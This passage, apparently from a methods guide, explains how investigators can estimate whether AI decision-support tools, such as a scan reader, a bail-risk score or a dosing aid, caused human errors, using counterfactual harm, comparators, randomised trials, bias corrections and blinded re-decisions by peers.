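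Schachtman Law calls Greenland's objections speculative. It argues that whoever relies on them bears the burden of proof, and that researchers can study the relevant subgroup or time period if there is serious evidence that timing matters. This is a fair point about who should lose when the evidence is weak, but it doesn't make a relative risk of 1.6 evidence that the exposure was harmless.

For decision support, the objection is stronger for the harm than for the error. A radiologist reading one scan either sees the bleed or doesn't, so the tool can't make the error happen sooner. But suppose software delays the treatment of sepsis, and patients who would have died in three weeks die in one. A study that counts deaths within 30 days would find no excess among them, even though the delay shortened each patient's life by two weeks. The investigator should therefore also compare when the deaths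 occurred.

### Counterfactual harm

The machine-learning paper *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm in a way that leads to the same table. Its example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% of patients survive, so a trial that counts only survivors would show no difference between them. But half of the patients killed by the second treatment, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered untreated, while the first treatment kills no one who would have lived.

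Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action by comparing it with a default action, such as giving no treatment. Given the action and its outcome, they calculate how much better off the person would have been under the default, averaging over the outcomes the default might have had and counting any that are no better as zero. For decision support, the default can be the person deciding alone, with a correct decision scored 1 and an error 0. The harm in a case that ended in error is then the probability of causation, which is the chance that the person would have been right alone. The average harm over all cases is *i*, the rate of induced errors.

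They also prove that the benefit of an action minus its harm equals the overall improvement. In the 10,000 cases, the improvement is 50 fewer errors. The totals would be the same whether the tool prevented 250 errors and caused 200, or prevented 400 and caused 350.

Collecting more cases of the same kind can't settle which of these is true. In Pearl's example, gamblers bet on a fair coin and win half the time whichever side they choose, so the choice seems to have no effect. Under the ordinary rules, though, a gambler who bet on heads and won would have lost by betting on tails, so the probability of causation is 100%. If the bookmaker instead ignores the bets and pays out whenever the coin lands heads, the winner would have won either way, and the probability is zero. Both games produce identical records, even in a controlled experiment, so telling them apart requires knowing the payment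 rules.

Decision support has no written rules of this kind, so researchers have to make assumptions about how people use it. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) study software that gives an expert a shortlist of possible answers and requires the expert to choose from it. They start from a decision an expert made alone and count the software as harmful if the same expert would have done worse with it. A hospital can apply this definition before installing any software. An investigator needs the version by Richens and colleagues, which starts from a decision made with the software.

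Suppose doctors working alone diagnose 850 of 1,000 patients correctly. The software's shortlist leaves out the right answer for 30 of those 850 and includes it for 120 of the 150 they misdiagnose. Straitouri and colleagues first assume that anyone who picks the right answer from a long list would also pick it from any shorter list that contains it. Under this assumption, the software harms exactly the 30 decisions where the doctor would have been right but the shortlist made the right answer unavailable. No experiment can check the assumption, because it is about what the same person would have done on the same case with a different list.

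A weaker, testable assumption is that experts do at least as well *on average* when a shorter list still contains the right answer. Doctors working alone make 120 errors on the cases where the shortlist includes the right answer, so under this assumption they make no more than 120 when using it. Some or all of those errors could be new, so the number of harmed decisions is between 30 and 150. Neither calculation applies directly to the missed bleed, because a radiologist can overrule an ordinary image reader, so a wrong result doesn't force her into an error.

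The answer also depends on which default is used for comparison. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, calculate that the first treatment for the disease harms 16% of patients, not zero, and that the second harms 20%. They object that Richens and colleagues compare each treatment only with no treatment, when the doctor could also have given the other one. For an image reader, this would mean comparing it with a better image reader, and that comparison can't separate the errors it induced from those it left unresolved.

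Beckers and colleagues also object to the underlying test of causation, which counts an action as a cause only if the outcome would have been different without it. Suppose that without the AI's "normal" result, the radiologist would have asked a colleague, who would have wrongly talked her out of reporting the bleed. She would have missed the bleed anyway, so the miss is an unresolved error and the probability of causation is zero. Yet the AI result actually reassured her, and the colleague said nothing. Their definition of causation allows the colleague's silence to be held fixed, so that the AI result counts as a cause. An investigator who finds a sequence like this should describe it, because the probability of causation will not reflect it.

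### Dividing responsibility between the person and the AI

Some researchers want a rule that assigns responsibility for each error. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) consider a system in which the AI decides alone when it is confident and flags doubtful cases for a person. They call induced errors "avoidable" and unresolved errors "inevitable".

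Under their rule, the person is responsible for an inevitable error if the AI flagged the case. The AI and the designers of its flagging mechanism are responsible for all other errors, including inevitable ones that the AI did not flag. They justify this on the grounds that a responsible AI should always consider asking for help, even when the help would have made no difference.

Qi and colleagues tried this on chest X-rays of patients with and without pneumonia. They used a weaker neural network as the AI and a stronger one in place of the doctor, so they could run both on every image and classify each error. They found 73 avoidable errors, 83 inevitable errors without a flag and 2 inevitable errors with a flag. The AI caused 73 of the 158 errors (46%) under the causal test, while the AI and its designers are responsible for 156 (99%) under the rule for responsibility.

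The gap between the 99% and the 46% consists of the 83 errors that the stand-in doctor would have made anyway. There may be good reasons to hold the designers responsible for those errors, but an investigator would be wrong to report the 99% as a finding about causes. The 46% also depends on the stronger network making errors on the same images as a real doctor, which the experiment did not test.

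Qi and colleagues also propose measuring overall blame as the increase in the error rate compared with people working alone, reduced to account for any cost savings. If the error rate does not increase, the measure is zero. It is zero for the tool in the 10,000 cases because people make fewer errors with the tool than without it, even though it induced at least 200 errors.

In a second study, Qi and colleagues replaced one of two human essay graders with GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The new pair's grades scored 0.478 against the reference grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They subtracted this score from 1 to get a degree of blame of 0.522, which assumes that human graders would have matched the reference grades perfectly. If two people grading the same essays would have scored 0.7, the increase in disagreement due to GPT-4 would be only 0.222.

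## Choosing a comparison and measuring how often people err without the tool

In the essay-grading example, GPT-4's degree of blame fell by more than half when it was compared with fallible human graders instead of perfect ones. Every investigator has to make a similar choice of *comparator*, the arrangement to compare the AI-assisted decision with, and then find out how often people err under it.

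### Which comparison to make

Suppose radiologists who use the image reader miss 18% of bleeds. A hospital could set this beside any of four figures:

| Comparator | Bleeds missed | Minimum chance that a given miss would have been avoided |
|---|---|---|
| The same radiologists today, with the software switched off | 15% | 17% |
| The older software that the hospital replaced | 12% | 33% |
| The procedure before any software, with two radiologists per scan | 8% | 56% |
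| An ideal expert with unlimited time | 2% | 89% |

*The same staff working unaided* is the closest match to the question about a single case, because it removes only the recommendation and keeps the same patients, equipment and night shift. But it can hide harm that came with the tool. If the hospital let the second reader go, or if its radiologists have lost skill by relying on the software, as researchers have reported in colonoscopy, radiologists working alone today will also do worse than the old department did.

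A comparison with *the procedure before the tool* captures those changes, so it suits an inquiry into the hospital's decision to adopt the software. Its weakness is that the old procedure might not have lasted. If the second radiologist was about to retire and the hospital could not find a replacement, double reading would have ended anyway.

*An older tool* is the right comparison when working without any tool was never a real option. For example, an airline that replaced TCAS with ACAS X would otherwise have kept using TCAS for collision warnings. However, this comparison can't reveal errors that both tools cause equally often.

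*An ideal expert* can help establish whether the bleed was visible at all. But no such expert was on duty, and the radiologists would have fallen short of that standard without the software too, so we can learn almost nothing from the 89% about what the software contributed.

The investigator should choose the comparator before seeing the error rates, because anyone who chooses afterwards can get almost any answer between 17% and 89%. Reporting two comparators is often useful. Here, going from two readers to one raised the miss rate from 8% to 15%, and adding the current software raised it to 18%, so losing the second reader increased misses more than the software's advice did.

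### Errors per decision and errors per day

A tool can lower the error rate and still lead to more errors. Suppose officers used to make 100 decisions a day about proposed targets and got 2% of them wrong, which is 2 errors a day. With a target-list system, they make 1,000 decisions a day and get 1% wrong, which is 10 errors a day, five times as many as before at half the error rate.

Which figure matters depends on what would have happened to the extra 900 decisions without the tool. If the errors fall evenly across all 1,000, then 9 of the 10 daily errors are in decisions that nobody would have made without it. For a family harmed by one of those, the lower error rate is irrelevant because the strike would not otherwise have happened. Scans are different because patients need them read whether or not the hospital has software. If another hospital would have read the extra 900, the investigator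 needs that hospital's error rate. If the scans would have waited in a queue for days, the investigator needs to know how the delay would have affected the patients.

The *denominator* of an error rate is the number of decisions among which the investigator counts errors, and both rates in a comparison have to use the same kind. If 50 of 1,000 scans contain a bleed and a radiologist misses 5 of them, she has missed a bleed in 0.5% of all scans, or 10% of the scans that contain one. A software maker that quoted the first kind of rate for its product and the second for radiologists would, on these scans, make its product's error rate look twenty times lower than it is.

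### Past records and before-and-after comparisons

Past records are the easiest source of a baseline. The hospital can count the bleeds its radiologists missed in the year before it installed the software, or on days when the software was down. But the hospital learns of a missed bleed only if the patient comes back or somebody rereads the scan, so old records usually understate the human error rate. Error rates during outages may also be unusual, because whatever stopped the software may have slowed the rest of the department, and radiologists who suddenly lose the software may be more careful than usual or out of practice.

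A before-and-after comparison sets the error rate since the tool was installed against the rate before, so it attributes to the tool the effects of everything else that changed over the same period. Studies of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points system that American courts use when deciding who must pay bail, illustrate this problem. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues summarise four before-and-after studies of the PSA in *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* Two found that judges released more people without bail, by 20 and 11 percentage points, with no matching change in missed court dates or new crimes. In the third, missed court dates fell from 30% to 24% and new crimes from 20% to 15%. The fourth found a long-term rise in missed court dates. At least three of the four measured a package of reforms that included the PSA, so they can't separate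 its effect from that of the other reforms.

A hospital can improve on a plain before-and-after comparison by finding a similar hospital that did not install the software. If misses fell by two percentage points at both over the same months, the software probably didn't cause the fall.

### Withholding the advice at random

The most reliable way to make the two groups of cases alike is to randomise whether the person sees the advice in each case. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial that did this with the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin.

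At an arrested person's first hearing there, a judge chooses between a "signature bond", which requires no deposit, and cash bail. The PSA uses the person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula uses the scores to recommend one of the two options. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court gave the judge this assessment in a randomly chosen half of hearings. The 2025 analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial.

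Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as wrong if the judge requires no deposit and the person commits a new crime, or if the judge imposes cash bail on someone who would have committed no crime without it. The court can see only the first kind of error, because once the judge has imposed bail, nobody finds out what the person would have done without it. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, and it is common in decision support. For example, a surgeon who operates never learns whether the patient would have recovered without surgery.

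Imai (2025), in slides with the same title as the paper, gives the counts for new crimes:

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| No deposit, then a new crime (wrong) | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| No deposit, no new crime (right) | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail (right or wrong, nobody knows) | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Random assignment gets around the missing outcomes. Because chance decided which cases went into which group, about the same share of people in each would have stayed out of trouble without cash bail. Some of them got a signature bond and are counted in the third row. The others got cash bail they didn't need. Nobody knows how many there were, but the two shares must add up to the same total in both groups. The third row is 0.7 percentage points higher when the judge saw the recommendation, so the share given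 unnecessary cash bail must be 0.7 points lower.

Visible errors were 1.1 points lower with the recommendation than without it, and the judge's overall error rate was about 1.7 points lower. That last estimate has a standard error of 3.6 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 5. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the PSA did not significantly improve the judge's decisions.

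Failing to detect a change in the error rate doesn't show that the tool made no difference. By the study's power calculation, a trial with 2,000 cases has an 82% chance of detecting a 10-point change in the error rate, but only a 30% chance of detecting a 5-point change.

The recommendations did affect the judge, whose decisions matched them in 76% of cases when they were shown and 70% when they were hidden. The researchers could calculate the second figure because the software produced a recommendation for every case, even when the judge did not see it. An investigator needs the same kind of record to compare how people perform with and without the tool on cases where its advice was wrong.

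Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the court would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge did if it had simply followed the PSA. The same was true of following Llama 3, a language model from Meta. These results are relevant to whether to replace the judge, but they don't help establish whether the recommendation misled the judge in a particular case.

The design measures the difference between the two error rates but not the human baseline itself, which an investigator also needs. Without the recommendation, the judge was certainly wrong in 22.4% of cases. Another 25.2% of defendants got cash bail, and any number of them may not have needed it, so the baseline could be anywhere between 22% and 48%. The minimum probability of causation depends on the error rate as well as on the difference. If the recommendation had raised the error rate by 5 percentage points, the minimum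 could be anywhere from 10% to 18%.

The gap closes if the incident is a crime by someone the judge released without a deposit. Errors of that kind are visible in both groups and were slightly less common with the recommendation, so the minimum is zero.

Even a wrong decision may not have caused the harm. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarise the results of the full trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Among people with the second-highest score for new crimes, 45% got a signature bond when the court had the PSA and 58% when it did not. Yet across all scores, 28% of people committed new crimes when the court had the PSA and 27% when it did not, a difference well within chance. Danser and colleagues estimate that the bail decision would change whether a person offends for only about 5% of those arrested. So an investigator who shows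 that the PSA led the judge not to set bail still has to show that bail would have prevented the crime.

### What repeated use does to the comparison

Case-by-case withholding also has a weakness, which is that habits formed with the tool carry over when the same person decides one case with the advice and the next without it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, prove that the usual estimate of the tool's effect is biased if each earlier exposure to the advice pushes results in the same direction. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time. An earlier analysis of the Dane County trial found no carry-over between cases, though the analysts acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect it.

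Wang and Baiocchi model several ways in which behaviour might change, including growing automation bias. Their model can be applied to scans that the software wrongly reports as normal. Suppose radiologists alone miss 20% of the bleeds in these scans, but miss 40% the first time they see the software's "normal" result. They trust the software more as they get used to it, and miss up to 60% if they see its results on every scan. In a trial that hides half the results, this added trust grows only half as much, so radiologists miss 50% of the bleeds when the result is on the screen. The trial gives a relative risk of 2.5 and a minimum probability of causation of 60%. In ordinary use, the figures would be 3 and 67%.

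A *staged introduction* avoids this by switching the tool on for whole people, departments or hospitals at different dates. Those still waiting provide the baseline for those who have started, so changes that affect everyone, such as a new scanner or a bad winter, cancel out. Wang and Baiocchi suggest also taking the tool away from some people at different dates, and keeping one group that always has it and another that never does. Suppose such a trial of the image reader gives these results:

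| Radiologists | Bleeds missed |
|---|---|
| Never used the software | 10% |
| Using it for the first time | 12% |
| Long used to it, and using it now | 18% |
| Long used to it, but now without it | 15% |

The software's immediate effect is 2 percentage points, and habit adds another 6. The last row shows *baseline drift*, a change in unaided human performance over time. Here the software caused the drift, because radiologists who have relied on it now have a miss rate without it that is 5 percentage points higher than that of colleagues who never had it.

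The investigator therefore has two possible human baselines. For estimating what would have happened with the software off that night, the baseline is 15% and the minimum probability of causation is 17%. For estimating what would have happened if the hospital had never bought the software, the baseline is 10% and the minimum is 44%. A hospital that switches the software off for a month after an incident and counts the misses will measure the first baseline, but could easily mistake it for the second.

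The main drawback of the full design is the number of people it needs. With five time periods, even the simplest version needs at least ten decision-makers, one per group. Dividing people among so many groups also makes the estimate of the tool's overall effect less precise than in a trial with only two groups. After an incident, it may be too late to use the design, because every radiologist in the hospital may already have used the software for years.

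### Recording an unaided judgement before showing the advice

A hospital can instead ask each radiologist to enter and lock a reading before seeing what the software found. This yields an unaided and an aided decision by the same person on the same case, so the investigator can count the cases in which a person changed from right to wrong. With two separate groups, the investigator knows only the totals and can work out only a range for that number.

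In the earlier example of 500 cases with wrong advice, one group made 100 errors alone and another made 300 with the tool, so the totals showed only that the advice induced at least 200 of the 300. Suppose instead that the same radiologists read 500 such scans before and after seeing the advice, and made 100 errors before and 300 after. The paired readings might show that they corrected 5 of their first 100 errors and repeated the other 95. Then 205 of the 300 final errors are new, so the advice induced 68% of them. If an inquiry later examines one of these scans, the investigator can look up what the radiologist thought before seeing the advice.

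However, asking for a first reading changes how people work. Some will hurry through it because they know the software's result is coming, which makes the baseline error rate look higher than it is. Others will stick to their first answer, so the software's advice misleads them less often than it would in ordinary use. The results therefore apply to a hospital that always asks for a first reading. If the incident happened where the software's result was on the screen from the start, the paired readings are still useful evidence, but about a somewhat different procedure. Paired readings also take time, which an emergency department may not have.

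### Missing denominators and unreported errors

Incident databases record errors but rarely the number of decisions people made without error. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) shows how hard it is to add that number later. It divides reported incidents with self-driving vehicles by the miles they drove and gets 1.67 incidents per million miles. But the miles are from California alone, while the incidents come from several jurisdictions and include near misses that no human driver would report to the police. The paper urges caution about comparing this rate with human drivers' rate of roughly 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles.

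An investigator without a denominator can still compare the mix of errors. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, did this for automated vehicles in the United States, where few operators publish their mileage. The share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, depending on which crashes counted as serious enough to report. Jang points out that this comparison can't show whether driverless vehicles crash more or less often than human drivers. The same limit applies to the image reader. If thin bleeds make up 60% of misses with the software and 30% without it, radiologists using the software might be missing more thin bleeds or fewer large ones.

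Waymo's comparison of its driverless cars with human drivers shows how much work a human baseline takes even when the number of miles driven is known, although the cars are not decision support because no person makes the final decision. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, against 3.77 for human drivers on comparable roads, a reduction of 82%. The human figure comes from police reports, and Waymo raises it because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction it would be about 2.6, and the reduction about 74%. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) adjusted the driverless count instead, reading the crash reports and keeping only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found that Waymo's rate for 2021 to 2024, counting crashes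 with and without injuries, was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Both corrections involve judgement. The 32% is a national estimate that may not fit a particular city, and Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective.

In a hospital, under-reporting of misses before a tool was installed can make the tool look more dangerous than it is. The software logs every scan, and staff may be quick to report a miss they can attribute to the new system. The same miss might have gone unrecorded before the installation. To correct for this, the hospital can have specialists reread a random sample of scans that radiologists reported as normal, from both before and after the installation, and count the bleeds they find.

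### Uncertain ground truth, unlike cases and observed staff

Counting errors requires *ground truth*, the best available determination of the right answer. Mistakes in the ground truth can hide a tool's effect. Suppose radiologists misread 1% of scans alone and 3% with the software, so the relative risk is 3 and the minimum probability of causation is 67%. If the reference answers are wrong for a random 2% of scans, the measured error rates rise to about 3% and 4.9%. The relative risk then appears to be 1.65, and the minimum probability of causation appears to fall to 39%. If the specialists who set the reference answers had seen the software's output, they may also have repeated its mistakes, which would then count as correct.

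Comparing accurate error rates can still mislead if the cases differ. Suppose radiologists working alone miss 2% of bleeds by day and 6% at night. In the old records, 30% of the bleeds arrived at night, so the overall baseline is 3.2%. The hospital now uses the software mainly at night, so 70% of the bleeds in the software's records arrived then, and radiologists using it miss 5% overall. Compared with the 3.2% baseline, the minimum probability of causation is 36%. If the old records had the same mix of day and night cases as the software's records, the baseline would be 4.8% and the minimum only 4%. Waymo makes a similar adjustment when it weights its human benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

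People may also work more carefully when they know somebody is counting their errors. This distorts the comparison less if researchers watch both groups, since both are likely to improve. It matters more if the investigator takes the baseline from a study and the error rate with the tool from ordinary shifts, because the investigator will then blame the tool for a difference caused by observation. Randomly withholding the tool's output doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a radiologist can see that the software's result is missing and may look harder at that scan.

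### How many decisions are enough

After an incident, a department may say that nobody there made this error before the tool arrived. Suppose the records are complete and show no such error in 3,000 decisions. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing none would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The clean record is therefore good evidence only that the rate was below about 1 in 1,000, or below about 1 in 100 if it covered just 300 decisions.

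Suppose the department then uses the tool for its next 3,000 decisions and makes three such errors. This is weak evidence that the tool raised the error rate. If the tool made no difference, each error was equally likely to fall in either period, and all three would fall in the second period one time in eight.

For more common errors, a standard formula gives the number of decisions needed in each group, where *a* is the error rate with the tool and *h* the rate without it:

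*n* = 7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *h*(1 − *h*)] / (*a* − *h*)²

The factor of 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using a two-sided test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference. Distinguishing an error rate of 4% from one of 3% takes about 5,300 decisions in each group. Distinguishing 0.4% from 0.3% takes about 55,000 in each group, although the relative risk is the same.

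With fewer decisions, the range for the probability of causation becomes too wide to use. If people make 40 errors in 1,000 decisions with the tool and 30 in 1,000 without it, the relative risk is 1.33, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.84 to 2.12. The minimum probability of causation could be anywhere from zero to 53%.

These numbers assume that each decision is independent. If the trial assigns radiologists, rather than individual scans, to one group or the other, a few careless readers can distort the result. If each radiologist reads 100 scans and the correlation between two readings by the same person is only 0.02, the trial needs about three times as many scans.

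Looking only at cases where the tool's advice is wrong can greatly reduce the number of cases needed. If people err on 60% of these cases with the tool and 20% without it, the formula gives about 20 per group, though it is rough for numbers this small. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, a hospital would need about 400 cases in each group to find those 20, and someone would still have to establish the right answer for all 800.

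None of this helps much with an error that people make once in 100,000 decisions. Pooling records from many hospitals gives more decisions to count, but the hospitals differ in their patients, staff and procedures. An investigator can learn more by giving the incident case to a small number of people without telling them the outcome or what the tool advised.

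## Giving the same case to people who have not seen the recommendation

An investigator can get a baseline from a *blinded re-decision*, in which comparable people decide the same case without knowing how it ended, and the investigator counts how many get it wrong. It would be quicker to show the file to an experienced radiologist and ask whether most colleagues would have found the bleed without the software. The blinded method is better because anyone who reads the file knows there was a bleed, and people are bad at ignoring what they know.

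### What knowing the outcome does to a judgement

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the original experiments on *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. Students in Israel read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students were not told how it ended. Others read an extra sentence giving one of four possible endings, usually a false one. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account.

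Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory was 21% among students who did not know the ending and 38% among those who had read that the Gurkhas won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events, and knowing the ending raised its estimated probability in all of them, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

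Two follow-up experiments came closer to what an investigator asks of an expert. In one, Fischhoff told students the ending and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They still put its probability 9.2 points higher than students who had not been told. In the other, students guessed how people who did not know the ending had answered, which is the kind of guess a radiologist makes when telling an inquiry that any colleague would have seen the bleed. Students who knew the ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not.

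Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. The reports of the two failures have such similar titles and summaries that they may describe the same data. One of them, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), found no significant effect among 431 Brazilians, though pooling all the comparisons gave a small one.

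These experiments used written accounts of obscure events. An expert who reviews a scan knowing the outcome also knows where to look. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone points out an abnormality, it can become so obvious that jurors see it too. It is then hard to persuade them that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it.

Hindsight bias leads people to underestimate how often humans err without the tool, so the tool looks more harmful than it is. Suppose radiologists miss a certain bleed 80% of the time with the software and 40% of the time alone. The formula for the bounds then gives a minimum probability of causation of 50%. If an expert who has seen the outcome guesses that radiologists alone would miss it only 10% of the time, the minimum appears to be 88%.

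Knowing the outcome also changes how people rate a decision, even when they know the exact odds the decision-maker faced, an effect called *outcome bias*. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that kills 8% of patients but relieves pain and adds years of life. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across 140 pairs of ratings for cases that differed only in outcome, they rated the decision higher after a success in 44% of pairs and higher after a failure in 9%. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the effect again.

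Outcome bias matters most when the investigator is also judging fault. A radiologist who accepted the software's "normal" result may have acted reasonably given how often the software is right, but a reviewer who knows that the patient is in a coma will tend to judge the radiologist's decision more harshly.

### How far expert reviewers disagree

Expert reviewers also disagree with each other. In 2001 Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer published a study in which physicians reviewed the records of 111 patients who had died in seven American veterans' hospitals. California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors* reports that the reviewers thought 22.7% of the deaths could have been prevented with optimal care, and that 6% were "probably or definitely preventable". But they often disagreed about which deaths these were.

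In *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, Manaseki-Holland, Lilford, Hofer and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the same 111 deaths, for which 13 physicians had written 383 reviews. Only about 23% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the deaths. The rest came from some reviewers being harsher than others and from inconsistency between one review and the next. For 191 deaths in England and Wales, differences between the deaths accounted for 27% of the variation. At that level of agreement, an investigator would need to average about 12 independent reviews to get a reliable rating of a single death.

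Disagreement also makes preventable deaths look more common than the reviewers as a group believe. In the American data, reviewers judged the death probably or definitely preventable in 8.6% of individual reviews. After Manaseki-Holland and colleagues adjusted for inconsistency, fewer than 1% of deaths met that standard in an average reviewer's judgment. A lawyer who consults several experts and picks the one who is sure to testify can therefore present a view that few of the others share.

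Reviewers disagree mostly about what would have happened under different care. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* found good agreement on whether a patient had suffered an adverse event, but only fair agreement on whether it was preventable.

Averaging 12 reviews makes the rating more consistent, but the reviewers may share the same hindsight bias. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues found no evidence that such ratings measure the true probability that a death was preventable, and recommended using them only to rank cases. The reviewers also compared the care with optimal care, the ideal-expert comparator, so even perfect agreement would not show how often ordinary physicians make the same error.

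### Asking the person who used the tool

The person who made the decision knows more about the incident than any reviewer, but may be wrong about which piece of advice caused the harm. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 people play a naval battle game with two AI advisers. Each minute, one adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend the player's carrier, and the other recommended how many to send to attack the enemy's.

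The timing of the defence affected the score more than the timing of the attack did. Players did best when they sent defenders late and gradually, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several immediately. After a bad game, many players kept the same defensive plan and delayed their attacks instead, against the attack adviser's usual advice. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong adviser.

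The evidence for this is indirect. Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from what players did in the next game and did not analyse the questionnaires in which players rated each adviser. The strategy they treated as best was only the one that had scored highest in these games. Still, many hospitals could face the same problem. If one program moves urgent scans up the queue and another marks possible bleeds, a radiologist may sincerely blame the wrong one. A blinded re-decision can test the two programs separately, with one group of peers for each program's output.

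### The substitution test

Safety investigators already use a *substitution test*, in which they ask whether a colleague with similar training and experience, in the place of the person involved, would probably have done the same in the same circumstances. If so, disciplining the individual makes little sense, because the next person in the job would be likely to make the same error. The test is common in "just culture" investigations of individual conduct.

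To judge whether people would have made the same error without the recommendation, investigators often ask a manager or a few senior colleagues. These people know how the case turned out, and hindsight can bias their guesses about what someone without that knowledge would have done. They may also judge by their own abilities. Fischhoff found that students who guessed how others had answered gave much the same estimates as students who answered for themselves. A senior radiologist who rarely misses a bleed may therefore underestimate how often junior colleagues miss one.

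Even an accurate answer may teach the investigator little about the software, because "the same circumstances" usually include the AI's advice. The test therefore estimates the error rate with the tool. If 16 of 20 colleagues would also have missed the bleed after seeing "normal" on the screen, the radiologist was not unusually careless. But the software may have misled all 16, or they might have missed the bleed anyway. To find out, the investigator has to ask about colleagues who did not see the advice, and observing them is better than guessing what they would do.

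### How to run a blinded re-decision

Before anyone reads a scan, the investigator writes down what will count as an error, how many people will take part and how to analyse the results. For the missed bleed, the definition of an error has to cover uncertain answers, such as a report that mentions a "possible bleed" and suggests another scan.

The peers should resemble the radiologist who was on duty. Specialists who read head scans all day would probably miss fewer bleeds than a general radiologist, which would make the baseline error rate too low. None of the peers should have heard about the incident, which usually rules out her own department. Their experience with the software also matters, because long-time users may give a different baseline from people who have never used it.

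Investigators have to hide the incident scan among ordinary ones, because a radiologist who receives a single scan from them will assume something is wrong with it. Radiologists have tried this in lawsuits. Health Imaging's *AJR* describes a method proposed by Semelka, in which radiologists read a disputed scan along with several others, including a control case and a matched case, without knowing about the dispute. The radiologists could not confirm the subtle findings that an expert witness had described. In 2013, AuntMinnie's *Start-up takes aim at bias in expert witness testimony* reported on Clear Review, a company that offered lawyers a similar service.

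If half of the scans show bleeds, the peers will soon expect them and look harder than they would on a normal shift, so a set of 40 scans might contain only two or three bleeds, including the one from the incident. The investigator also has to remove names, dates and anything else that could identify the patient.

Peers must not see what the original radiologist decided. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* examined data on 1.1 million women in England whose mammograms were each read by two people. When the first reader had recalled a woman for more tests, the second was more likely to do the same if they could see that decision.

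Peers should have the same information and time as the radiologist. If she had the referral note, one earlier scan and about four minutes, so should they. Recreating the original information takes more work when the decision depended on a written record. For the dosing error, the investigator would have to reconstruct the order screen as it stood at 22:05, with the wrong weight of 180 kg and without the later notes about kidney damage. If the doctor could have opened the spring record showing a weight of 83 kg, the peers need to be able to open it too.

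The investigator then divides the peers at random into two groups. One works unaided, and the other sees the original advice exactly as the software displayed it. The aided group should see the software's real output, most of which will be right, on all 40 scans, because showing advice only on the incident scan would draw attention to it. Each person reads the incident scan only once, because they may remember it the second time.

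Finally, someone who doesn't know which group each report came from marks it right or wrong under the written definition. The investigator should also ask the peers whether they recognised any of the cases.

Once the answers are locked, the investigator can reveal the outcome and ask for opinions. Canadian Lawyer's *When radiologists get it wrong* recommends this order for expert witnesses, who can then say that they reached their conclusion before they knew what happened. In *Prevalence, features, and explanations of missed and misinterpreted pancreatic cancer on imaging*, reviewers also reassessed the scans blind first. One of them then learned where each tumour was and classified the discrepancies, separating abnormalities the original reader had not seen from those seen but misinterpreted. In an AI incident, that distinction can help explain how the advice misled people, but it should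 not change the error count.

### What 40 radiologists can show

Suppose 20 radiologists read the incident scan without the software and 8 miss the bleed. Another 20 read it with the software's "normal" result and 16 miss it. The human baseline is 40% and the error rate with the software is 80%, so the minimum probability of causation is (80 − 40)/80, or 50%. Unusually, the maximum is also below 100%. Only 60% of the radiologists caught the bleed without the software, so the maximum is 60/80, or 75%.

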